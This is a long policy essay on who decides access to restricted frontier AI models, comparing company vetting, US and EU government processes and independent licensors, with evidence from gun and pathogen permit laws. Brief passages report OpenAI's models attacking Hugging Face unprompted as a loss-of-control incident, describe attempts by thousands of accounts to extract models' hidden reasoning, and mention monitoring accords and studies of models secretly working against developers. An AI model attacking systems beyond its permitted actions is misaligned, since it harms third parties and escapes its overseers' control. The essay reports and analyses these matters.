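*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) studied the effects of licensing by comparing the same occupations in states that license different shares of the workers. Licensing all workers in an occupation instead of none raised average wages by about 15% and cut employment by about 29%. Customers valued the licensed services more, but this made up for only about 80% of the price increase. Kleiner and Soltas estimated that licensing destroyed about 12% of the value that the occupation created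 for workers and customers.

These percentages don't carry over to AI. Working without a licence is illegal in most licensed occupations, but Tomas can still test software with other tools. The effect on him should be smaller, unless clients start insisting on work that only a restricted model can do. Like licensing, though, restricting access can raise quality and still shut out competent people, so proof that approved users do excellent work would not settle whether the entry rules are too strict.

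### "Trusted" as a selling point

Approved firms could also gain if customers treat access as a mark of quality. In an Aspen Digital paper, four Comcast employees argue that unexplained access decisions can create commercial advantages that shape customers' choices and amount to "de facto market gatekeeping". They offer no data, and they have an interest in making this argument because Comcast, a large company, would like early access itself.

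Chiara Farronato and colleagues, in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), studied a website where people hire plumbers, electricians and other tradespeople. The site showed when it had verified a licence, but customers gave this little attention compared with prices and reviews.

A hospital choosing a security firm usually has less information than someone choosing a plumber. Security firms rarely have hundreds of public reviews, and clients often can't tell a thorough test from a careless one, because both may produce a report that finds nothing serious. That would make a "trusted" label more valuable. This effect is plausible, but it has the weakest evidence.

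### Power over resellers and rivals

Many people reach OpenAI's models through other companies, such as model routers, which send each request to whichever developer's model suits it best. On 21 October 2026 OpenAI published a rule requiring services that give other people direct access to its models to get its approval. The rule has been in force since 20 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) says apps that only use a model for their own features are exempt. Approved services must investigate suspected misuse, coordinate their enforcement and have safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards.

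There is a good safety reason for this, since vetting is pointless if a refused applicant can buy the same access from a reseller. Some of the scientists Anthropic blocked had reached Claude through resellers. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) describes a further requirement that approved services keep out users whom another service has banned.

OpenAI also has a financial motive. Huxiu reports that some Chinese resellers share out large pools of accounts and charge 5% to 30% of the official price. One audit found that almost 46% of model identity tests on such services failed, which suggests that many supply a different model from the one they advertise. Closing these services protects both OpenAI's revenue and some of its users. But Huxiu also expects approval to shield large compliant platforms, such as OpenRouter, from competitors.

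Anthropic took a narrower approach. According to *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026), since 12 November it has banned both reselling subscriptions through third-party proxies and misrepresenting who the end users are. Authorised resellers can continue to operate.

OpenAI's new rules also forbid using its models' answers to train competing AI systems. Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) notes that this covers even people who only supply labels, rankings or corrections for the training. OpenAI had reason to worry about copying, since over two days in July more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests that tried to make its models reveal their hidden reasoning. Still, the ban applies only to models that compete with OpenAI. It would cover a harmless rival but not a dangerous noncommercial model, so safety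 can't fully explain it.

The clearest example of a developer's power over a rival is OpenAI's plan to cut off the coding tool Cursor, which depends on other companies' models. After Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in August that it meant to end the tool's access in November because it could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms. In December, The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reported a new agreement with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their answers. Cursor, now called Grok Build, kept its access and gained OpenAI's newest models.

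The agreement shows that a restriction on a rival need not be permanent, and that a contract can sometimes replace a ban. But SpaceX had plenty of lawyers and something to offer in return. A small coding company in the same position might have lost its customers before OpenAI responded.

### Models that developers keep for themselves

When a company withholds a model from all outside users, its own staff can still use it. In November 2026 Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that people inside OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Many employees wondered whether the technology had become too powerful for the public, and some wanted to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's summary of the report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

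According to the same report, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. If the proofs are right, outside mathematicians benefit once they can read them, although they had no chance to find them first.

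Critics worry more about withheld models being used for AI research, because a developer can keep what it learns. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a withheld model makes its developer's research 20% faster, so that a year's work takes ten months. If rivals still need twelve months for each generation of models, the developer gains two months each time and is ten months further ahead after five generations. This is the mechanism most likely to produce lasting entrenchment, because the advantage builds on itself and neither customers nor competitors can see how large it is. But rivals with withheld models of their own would get the same speedup.

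Withholding a model also costs a developer money. Anthropic told Axios that it may hold back releases even at a commercial cost, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. For example, OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face in July without any customer's help. A developer that withholds a model for safety should therefore restrict its own staff's use too. If it doesn't, outsiders can reasonably suspect that it also wants exclusive use of the model.

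Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise, reported by Axios, that would offer advanced systems only through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications. This would spread the benefits more widely than withholding the systems completely, but the developer would choose which industries and sciences got help.

### Access without anyone to use it

Supporters of restriction can fairly reply that people without access still receive the fixes large vendors make. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt think Glasswing and OpenAI's programme benefit all defenders for this reason.

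Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, accept that some of large firms' spending on security benefits ordinary users, but they worry about "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old systems and have few security staff. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had trained any staff in cybersecurity in the past year.

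Many such organisations have escaped attack because they weren't worth a skilled criminal's time. For example, a criminal won't spend $5,000 worth of labour to attack a small clinic if he expects to make only $2,000. If AI cuts the cost to $500, he can expect a profit of $1,500 and will attack.

Giving a clinic a restricted model does not help much if nobody there knows how to use it. Ee and Kraprayoon make the same point about hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which have to compete with banks for security staff and can't interrupt their work to try out new tools. They add that security vendors have little reason to build products for such a small and varied group of customers. Running costs are another obstacle, since Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

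Open release would therefore also favour organisations with money and staff, which weakens the case that restriction is what entrenches them. The case remains much stronger where restriction shuts out small firms that have the skills and lack only the model. Tomas, for example, could use Mythos immediately if he had access. If the clinic can't use the tool itself, it needs help from someone like him, and that help may become more expensive if restriction leaves the clinic to choose among a few large approved vendors.

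### Telling entrenchment from a passing advantage

The simplest test of whether restricted access entrenches firms is to compare those that had early access with those that didn't, once everyone has the same model. Suppose approved firms grow by 12% in a year while similar firms without access grow by 4%. If both groups grow equally fast once the excluded firms get access, and those firms gradually win back customers, the advantage was temporary. If the approved firms keep growing faster, something else is preserving their advantage, such as long contracts, a reputation for being trusted or rules that count past access in an applicant's favour.

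Comparing firms that have access with firms that don't is misleading if the developer chose the better firms, since they would have grown faster anyway. If a programme had more qualified applicants than places, the developer could avoid this problem by choosing among them by lottery and giving the rest access six months later. Any difference between the two groups would then come from access or chance, and with enough firms researchers could rule out chance.

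A developer could also publish simpler indicators of entrenchment, such as how long small and large applicants wait, how many it approves, and how often an approved firm loses its place for poor conduct. A programme is not very entrenched when new firms keep joining and careless ones sometimes have to leave, even if most of its members are large.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
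|---|---|---|
| Open criteria | Applicants know what they have to prove, and favouritism is easier to spot | A published requirement can still be too expensive |
| Reserved places | Skilled small firms get the model at the same time as large ones | Small users take more of the reviewers' time for each person approved |
| Subsidised use | Firms with little money can run the model | Credits are nearly useless without staff |
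| A duty to share repairs | People without access benefit from the head start | Approved firms keep what they learn from using the model |

Open criteria are the easiest measure to adopt, and a developer has no good excuse for not having them. Aspen Digital wants the rules to state who is eligible, what participants must do, in what order access expands, who coordinates the process and who defines the rules. But it would also base eligibility largely on whether an organisation's failure would have serious national consequences. Comcast would easily pass that test and Tomas never could, so open criteria can still favour the people who propose them.

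Reserving places for small firms would do more for competition. A developer could set aside a fifth of its places for firms with fewer than fifty employees, provided they pass the same safety checks as everyone else. This makes sense for exploit-writing, where a small firm may be as skilled as a large one. For pathogen design, the reserved places should go only to laboratories that a reviewer can inspect, because more competition doesn't justify using a less safe laboratory.

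Money for hospitals and water companies should go mainly to people rather than credits. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest paying for engineers to work inside these organisations, and perhaps for a national programme to train them. They also cite a US government project that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and repair flaws in hospital systems.

An approved firm that finds a flaw in software other people also use should have to tell the software's maintainers and give them any fix it has written, within 90 days for example. Some firms might respond by searching only their own products for flaws. An AI developer could discourage this by considering a firm's help with shared software when deciding whether to renew its access.

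Resellers need a separate solution. OpenAI could publish what it requires of them, finish each review within a fixed time, and separate its safety conditions from its rules about competitors. OpenAI's *Usage Policies* allow appeals of enforcement mistakes, and a reseller that fails the review should be able to appeal too.

None of this limits what a developer does with a model it keeps for itself. The developer could reserve some time on the model for outside scientists, supervise their work, and check the model's answers before the scientists take them out of the building. It could also publish how much of its own research depends on the model. Both steps are currently voluntary, and the developer with the biggest lead would have the most to lose by taking them.

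## Who may decide: companies, governments or independent licensors

AI companies can choose whether to explain their refusals or reserve places for small firms, because no American law seems to require either. Businesses may normally turn a customer away because he is rude or because they have enough work. A licensing authority, however, decides whether someone may carry on an activity at all, so we expect it to follow published rules and hear appeals. In law, OpenAI and Anthropic only choose their customers, since Tomas, the freelance security researcher, can still use other tools.

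### When choosing customers becomes licensing

A company's choice of customers starts to work like licensing when there are few other suppliers, the customer has a lot at stake, and nobody outside the company can correct a mistake. A luxury watchmaker may have few rivals and hear no appeals, but nobody's career depends on its watches. A supermarket sells necessities, but a shopper it bans can shop at another one.

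The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Nine firms controlled the grain elevators in Chicago, and farmers across the Midwest had little choice but to use them. The Court let Illinois cap the firms' prices because the owners had used their property in a way that affected the public. The firms remained private, and OpenAI could likewise remain a private company while following public rules about refusals.

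In April 2026, very few companies had a good exploit-writing model, so a company that refused Tomas access to one had nearly the power of a licensor. The refusal mattered less by late August, when he could download GLM-5.3. But the company regains this power with each new restricted model, and has more power over a virologist who needs the best model for a vaccine than over a curious student.

### What would give anyone the authority

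In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that someone normally has authority over you if you would do better at acting on the reasons you already have by following their instructions than by judging for yourself. For example, a patient who wants to get well should follow her pharmacist's advice about which drugs not to combine, because the pharmacist knows more. She should let the advice replace her own guess rather than weigh the two together.

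Tomas already has a strong reason to keep dangerous tools away from criminals. If OpenAI understands the model's dangers better than he does, he should probably follow its rules on storing exploits. But Raz thought authority varies with the subject and the person. OpenAI isn't obviously a better judge of Tomas's honesty than the clients who have worked with him for ten years. And when it refuses him access, it isn't asking him to obey anything. The more useful question is whether the public would prevent more harm by accepting OpenAI's list of approved users than by relying on someone else's list.

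Critics object that Raz makes authority depend too much on results. Scott Hershovitz argued in 2003 that Raz's theory can't explain why democratic procedures matter. Residents could reasonably refuse to be governed by an expert committee even if it might run their town better than the elected council.

The philosopher Seth Lazar adds a requirement of publicity in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024). He argues that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether people who exercise power through complex and often secret computer systems follow a proper procedure and are the right ones to hold that power. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the whole community as well as to the person affected. If OpenAI told Tomas that he failed because of a blurred passport photo, he could correct the problem, but nobody else could see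 whether the company refuses most freelancers.

### The case for company discretion

The company that built a model usually knows it best, because it has run the tests and seen the attempts at misuse. It can also act quickly. Anthropic trained a new classifier within three weeks of the government's objection to Fable 5, and a legislature might not have held a hearing in that time. These are good reasons to let companies decide what a model will do for an approved user, but weaker reasons to let them decide who gets approved. An intelligence agency knows more about which applicants work for a hostile state, and a professional body knows more about which testers are competent.

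Companies also pay for some of their mistakes. California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The prospect of a lawsuit makes a company more careful, but it can also lead it to refuse users it should accept. Suppose Tomas would pay OpenAI $2,400 a year, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that he would cause damage that would cost the company $50 million. The expected loss is $5,000, so a company that cared only about money would refuse him, even if his work would save his clients $20,000.

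Companies have too little incentive to prevent catastrophes. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much. A pandemic that killed 80 million people would do about a thousand times as much harm, if we value preventing each death at $13 million. So a company that considers only its own losses will be too strict with freelancers and too lax about pandemic risks.

The best argument for company discretion is that somebody has to decide and no law assigns the job to anyone else. Without vetting, Anthropic would have had to give Mythos to everyone or to nobody. That justifies letting companies decide for now, but they can publish their criteria or hire an outside reviewer without a law requiring it.

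### The US government steps in

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the government a part in these decisions. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can voluntarily give the government such a model for up to 30 days before any other partner gets it. They can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. Tomas would normally have to wait for the public release.

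The order does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing models. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a firm that officials leave off the partner list would have to sue under some other law. The order instructs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, sometimes including covered models. It does not address who may use AI to design pathogens, because the classified test covers only hacking.

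In Raz's account, the government's claim to authority depends partly on its expertise. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported criticism that the order left out CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which shares responsibility for setting up the tests, had lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* noted that the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, also had a role in the provision on designating models, which could let politics influence a technical judgment.

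Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the administration. In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, O'Brien (2026) quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, who complained that there was "No law. No process. No oversight." OpenAI hadn't named the customers, so outsiders couldn't judge whether officials had chosen well. By August, the arrangement had ended and GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's general model.

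On 14 July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which the government, software companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The White House (2026) announcement did not mention choosing who gets AI models. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists several questions that officials left open, including who takes part and how long participants keep their findings to themselves. That delay matters to any hospital that runs the same software but is outside the group.

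Three days later CNBC published *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), based on two anonymous sources. One person said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

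Both accounts may be partly true. The order lets officials help choose partners, and OpenAI had just released a model to customers officials had approved, so "entirely" is hard to believe. But no published rule gives the White House a veto, and the claim about Gold Eagle seems to rest on one person's account. As RUSI points out, companies had also learned from the June directive that the government can order them to do what it first requests as a favour.

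Officials finished the voluntary framework on 1 August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that they previewed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Officials did not plan to publish it, and it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a place on the partner list as perhaps one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

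In September more than 25 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may have to stay secret but argues that the government must disclose its standards and requirements. This seems right. There is a case for keeping the exact test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. But publishing what a water company must do to qualify as a trusted partner would not enable anyone to hack it.

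The framework was still secret on 6 October, when Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported another push for its release. The White House doesn't appear to have published it since. Officials have meanwhile turned to how companies control their own models. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord promising internal monitoring, teams to check the monitoring, outside auditors and an independent board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these controls gives a refused applicant reasons or an appeal.

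### Published powers in Europe

In the European Union, officials inspect models under public rules. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, demand information and documents from developers. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in court. RUSI contrasts this with the American process, whose criteria outsiders cannot see.

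The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but neither it nor the AI Office decides which users, such as security researchers, may have access to one. The EU's system is therefore a good example of how to supervise AI companies, but it wouldn't give Tomas anywhere to appeal.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

The think tank RUSI warns that treating access as a matter of national security has three consequences. The first is fragmentation, because each company and government sets its own tiers. Some security researchers have told RUSI that they don't know what kind of access they have or how much testing it allows.

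Fragmentation also has an advantage, since a refused applicant can try elsewhere. Suppose three companies each wrongly refuse 5% of honest applicants and stop 80% of attackers, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only one honest applicant in 8,000 would be refused by all three, compared with one in 20 under a single licensor with the same error rates. But 49% of attackers would get access from at least one company, compared with 20% under the single licensor. Having several licensors therefore makes more sense for ordinary hacking tools than for pathogen design. In practice the companies' mistakes are probably related, because they use similar criteria. For example, applying to all three would not help Tomas if they all refuse people without an employer.

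RUSI uses "exclusion" to mean that people outside the United States depend on decisions made there. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI, the British government's testers, until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that the White House wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. AISI has since published results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the Americans haven't shut it out altogether. Still, keeping an ally's testers away from a model makes it less likely that anyone will find its dangers early.

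The last criticism is capture, by which RUSI mainly means that governments could gain control over the companies. Without a common standard, each company has to negotiate alone with officials who can also award or withhold contracts. Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse officials' requests because the Pentagon had already declared it a supply-chain risk. With a published standard, a company could at least cite the rule if a minister made an improper request.

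### Responsible Advanced Access

The paper from Aspen Digital proposes a common standard for hacking models, which it calls Responsible Advanced Access. The precedent is the way people now report software flaws. In the early years some researchers published flaws immediately, while some companies denied that the flaws existed. From the late 1980s, coordinating bodies developed rules that gave companies time to make repairs and gave honest researchers some protection. The paper sets out five questions that a public system should answer:

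1. **Who is eligible?** Organisations whose failure would endanger security, the economy or the public, or whose technology makes them likely to find something useful.
2. **What must they do?** Handle the model securely, test in a structured way and share what they learn.
3. **In what order does access expand?** In phases, so that repairs can begin before more people get the model.
4. **Who coordinates?** Existing bodies, such as the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee and the councils that represent each industry.
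5. **Who defines the rules?** The paper asks for clear terms, limits and penalties, but it doesn't name anyone to write them.

The missing name matters because the paper's main complaint is that companies make these decisions alone. One of its four authors, all Comcast employees, has led a working group at the advisory committee it suggests, and two have co-chaired a committee of the communications industry's council. Their experience is useful, but it means Comcast would already have influence in the bodies running the process. The proposal would clearly improve on unexplained decisions, since applicants would at least know the criteria. But it includes no right to appeal, so a refused applicant could do little with that knowledge.

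### Comparing the three

An independent licensor would be a body that a legislature creates to decide on applications, and neither the companies nor ministers could easily remove its members. No such body exists for AI, but Britain has one, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, that licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. Its chair and at least half of its members must come from outside the field. It gives reasons for its decisions, and applicants can appeal.

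The table compares the companies' current practice and the American government's process with what a well-designed licensor could offer.

| | Company | Government ministry | Independent licensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Partly, in forms and help pages | Not in the American framework | Yes, if the law requires them |
| Reasons for refusal | Few | No public duty to give any | Yes, apart from genuine secrets |
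| Appeal | None to an outsider | No right to one under the June order | To a tribunal or court |
| Independence | Sells the model and competes with some applicants | Independent of companies, but open to political pressure | Good, if its members and budget are secure |
| Speed | Potentially days | Weeks, if officials test the model first | Probably months |
| Outside audit | Evaluators study the models | None made public | Yes, if the law provides for it |

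The main problem with an independent licensor is that it is slow. In 2016, the embryo authority approved a well-known application to edit embryos' genes after roughly four months. That wait may be tolerable for virology, where a project can last for years, but for hacking tools, four months could be defenders' entire lead over attackers.

Dividing the work therefore makes sense. Legislators should set the main criteria, and the company should apply them within a fixed time, because it knows the model and can act quickly. An independent licensor should hear appeals. It should also make the first decision for the most dangerous work in biology, where delay does less harm than approving the wrong person. A ministry can provide intelligence about hostile states and order a suspension in an emergency, but the order should expire within weeks unless a court or the legislature extends it.

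A company could object that nobody should force it to give a dangerous capability to a person it distrusts. This objection is serious, especially in biology. In response, the appeal body could order the company to decide again and give proper reasons, and order access only where the company plainly broke its own rules. Companies can try this without waiting for a law. In 2020 Meta set up an outside board to hear appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and promised to follow its rulings on individual posts. The board hears only a tiny share of the appeals it gets, so an AI company would need a larger one.

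### What the decider owes an applicant

Whoever decides should tell applicants the criteria beforehand, answer by a deadline, and explain a refusal well enough that an honest applicant can respond. Otherwise, officials with wide discretion, such as those who once decided on gun permits in some American states, may favour people they know.

Security limits how much a reviewer can explain about a refusal. The reviewer can tell Tomas that they couldn't confirm he has clients, so he knows what to send next. But telling an applicant which sentence the software flagged may show an attacker how to word the next request. If a refusal depends on secret intelligence, someone with a security clearance who doesn't work for the decider should check it on the applicant's behalf.

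### What evaluators need to see

Because an appeal corrects only one decision, it takes an audit to show that a company regularly refuses the wrong people. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, what it calls "deep access". ITPro reports that, depending on the work, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models during training. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

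This is unusually generous access, but OpenAI chose the evaluators. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The announced projects cover how models behave and how they are monitored, not how applicants are treated. There is also no agreed minimum level of access for evaluators. RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated.

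To audit vetting, an evaluator would need to use the model with and without its safeguards to see how much capability refused applicants are denied. She would also need a random sample of applications with the company's reasons for each decision, and the right to publish her conclusions without the company's permission. If she re-examined 200 of 5,000 refusals and found that 30 applicants should have passed, she could estimate that the company had wrongly refused between 500 and 1,000 people. At half an hour per file, the review would take one person two and a half weeks, and the auditors whom the six companies have promised to hire could do it.

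## Lessons from licensing firearms, pathogens and controlled drugs

No outsider seems to have audited AI vetting in this way yet. But for decades American officials have decided who may buy a handgun, grow anthrax or keep heroin in a laboratory, and researchers have studied some of the results.

### Permits to buy a handgun

Federal law makes licensed gun dealers check a buyer's background but exempts private sellers. Some states close this gap with permit-to-purchase laws, which require buyers to get a permit from the police even for private sales. Connecticut adopted one in 1995. Applicants there must give fingerprints, pass a background check and take a safety course. Anyone the police refuse can appeal to a state board whose members include nominees of police organizations and shooting clubs.

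*Association Between Connecticut's Permit-to-Purchase Handgun Law and Homicides* (Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues, 2015) estimated the law's effect by comparing Connecticut with a weighted average of other states that had tracked Connecticut's homicide rate before the law. Over the next ten years, Connecticut had 40% fewer gun homicides than that average. The study found no fall in killings without guns, which is what one would expect if the law worked by keeping guns from dangerous people.

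The 40% figure is probably too high, and its weak point is the comparison with synthetic Connecticut. Rhode Island made up 72% of synthetic Connecticut, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. VerBruggen (2015), in *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?*, objected that an odd spike in Rhode Island's crime made Connecticut look good. Gelman (2015), a statistician, thought another critic had a point about New York City, where homicides fell from 1,177 in 1995 to 539 in 2005. Connecticut is next door and may have shared the causes of that decline. Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, report that a later study, with data up to 2017, estimated a 28% reduction.

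Missouri did the reverse, repealing in August 2007 a law that had required permits from the local sheriff since 1921. In *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*, Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019) compared Missouri with its eight neighbouring states. They worried that the recession, which began at about the same time, might have affected more violent states differently from less violent ones, so they split the neighbours into two groups.

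| Gun homicides per 100,000 people a year | 1999–2007 | 2008–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 4.7 | 6.1 | +1.4 |
| Neighbours with higher rates (Arkansas, Illinois, Tennessee) | 5.2 | 5.3 | +0.1 |
| Neighbours with lower rates (Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Nebraska, Oklahoma) | 2.7 | 3.2 | +0.5 |

Subtracting each group's change from Missouri's gives 0.9 to 1.3 extra deaths per 100,000 people, a rise of 17% to 27%. In a state of about six million people, that is roughly 54 to 78 more deaths a year. A larger share of the guns police recovered after crimes also came from Missouri sellers, which fits the idea that the repeal made guns easier to buy there.

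When Missouri repealed its permit law, it also passed a "stand your ground" law, which lets people use deadly force without first trying to retreat. Such laws seem to increase homicides too. To check whether this explained the rise, Hasegawa and colleagues treated other states as if they had also repealed a permit law in August 2007. Of the sixteen that adopted stand-your-ground laws within a few years of Missouri, only Oklahoma showed a bigger rise than Missouri, and in only one of the two comparisons. So the stand-your-ground law probably doesn't explain most of Missouri's increase, though it may explain some of it.

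These two studies cover only two states, and Daniel Webster, a public health researcher, helped write both. RAND (2026), a research organisation that spent ten years reviewing American gun studies, says it is now more confident that permit-to-purchase laws may reduce homicides. Napoletano's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026) reports that RAND still rates the evidence as only "limited", below "moderate" and "supportive" on its scale. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* calls much the same evidence "strong". RAND's caution seems more reasonable, but the direction of the effect is fairly consistent.

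The design of a check may matter as much as having one. Siegel (2024) compared 48 states in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* and found fewer gun homicides where buyers needed a permit, but not where the law only extended background checks to private sales. One explanation is that many people ignored the background-check laws. Degli Esposti and colleagues mention that many county officials in Colorado said they would not enforce the state's law.

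Williams (2018), in *Race and Gun Violence in the United States*, estimated that Missouri's repeal of its permit law raised the gun homicide death rate among Black Missourians by 17%, and found no evidence of a rise among white residents. A permit law may therefore do the most good for the people already in most danger. But none of these studies counts the honest applicants whom sheriffs refused, so we don't know whether Black Missourians also bore more of that burden.

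### "May issue" and "shall issue"

States have used two kinds of permit for carrying a concealed gun in public. Under a "shall issue" law, officials must give a permit to anyone who meets published criteria. Under a "may issue" law, they can refuse someone who meets those criteria if they doubt her character or don't think she has a good enough reason to carry a gun.

This kind of discretion has a poor record on fairness. In 1956, after someone bombed his house in Montgomery, Martin Luther King Jr. applied for a permit to carry a gun, and local authorities refused. Sixty years later, a man in New York admitted bribing officers in the police department's licence division to get his clients permits quickly. These two cases don't show how often officials abused their power, but a refused applicant would have had trouble proving abuse because the law didn't say what was enough to qualify for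 a permit.

New York required applicants to show "proper cause" for carrying a handgun, which its courts interpreted as a special need that set them apart from other people. One applicant, Robert Nash, cited a string of robberies in his neighbourhood, but officials let him carry a gun only for hunting and target shooting, not for general self-defence. In *New York State Rifle and Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the requirement violated the constitutional right to bear arms, because ordinary citizens should not have to prove a special need to exercise a right. The ruling undermined similar laws in five other states and Washington, D.C.

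The judges left "shall issue" laws standing, including those that require background checks and training, but warned that very long waits or very high fees could also be unconstitutional. They also rejected the kind of balancing that the proportionality test involves, so evidence that a gun restriction saves lives is no longer enough to justify it. The government has to show that the restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns.

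New York's public defenders had supported the challenge and told the Court that virtually all of their clients charged with carrying a gun without a licence were Black or Hispanic. After the ruling, the state passed a new law that still required "good moral character" and also required applicants to list their social media accounts. A federal appeals court allowed the character requirement but blocked the social media requirement.

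But removing discretion may have made people less safe. Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2017) estimated that violent crime was 13% to 15% higher ten years after states gave people a right to carry. Critics reran the analysis and more often found reductions. The dispute was partly over whether Wyoming, with 600,000 people, should count as much as Texas, with 28 million. In 2020, RAND's *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* called the evidence for an increase limited. Napoletano reports that by 2026 RAND had given its highest rating to the finding that "shall issue" laws increase homicides and violent crime.

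This is the best argument for letting a licensor use its judgment, but it is weaker than it looks. Suppose officials with discretion approve 100 of 10,000 applicants, and officials bound by easy criteria approve 9,000. If crime then rises, the cause may be the 8,900 extra guns in public, and the state could have avoided most of them by publishing stricter criteria. Instead, by Parker's count in *Guns in Public*, 29 states have dropped the permit requirement since 2013.

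### Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens

The American select agent programme controls a list of pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. Congress ordered the list in 1996 because dangerous microbes were easy to obtain, as *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts. At first the rules mainly covered laboratories that sent the microbes to each other. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to possession and to individual scientists.

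A laboratory that handles certain dangerous pathogens now has to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, accept inspections and name everyone who needs access. Each person sends fingerprints to the FBI, which checks its records as part of a "security risk assessment." Approval lasts up to three years.

The law bars people with a serious criminal conviction or charge, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people a court has committed to a mental institution, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, and foreigners in the country illegally. It also bars citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, unless they are permanent residents. If Leila, the Iranian exile who defends other exiles' phones in Berlin, were a virologist who moved to Atlanta on a work visa, she could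 not work with Ebola there until she got a green card. This nationality bar is still far narrower than the one in the AI directive of June 2026, which also excluded Danes.

These criteria leave officials little room for favouritism, and a refused scientist can appeal in writing, but the appeal goes to the department that refused her. The lifelong bar is also crude, since someone whom a court committed at nineteen is still barred at fifty.

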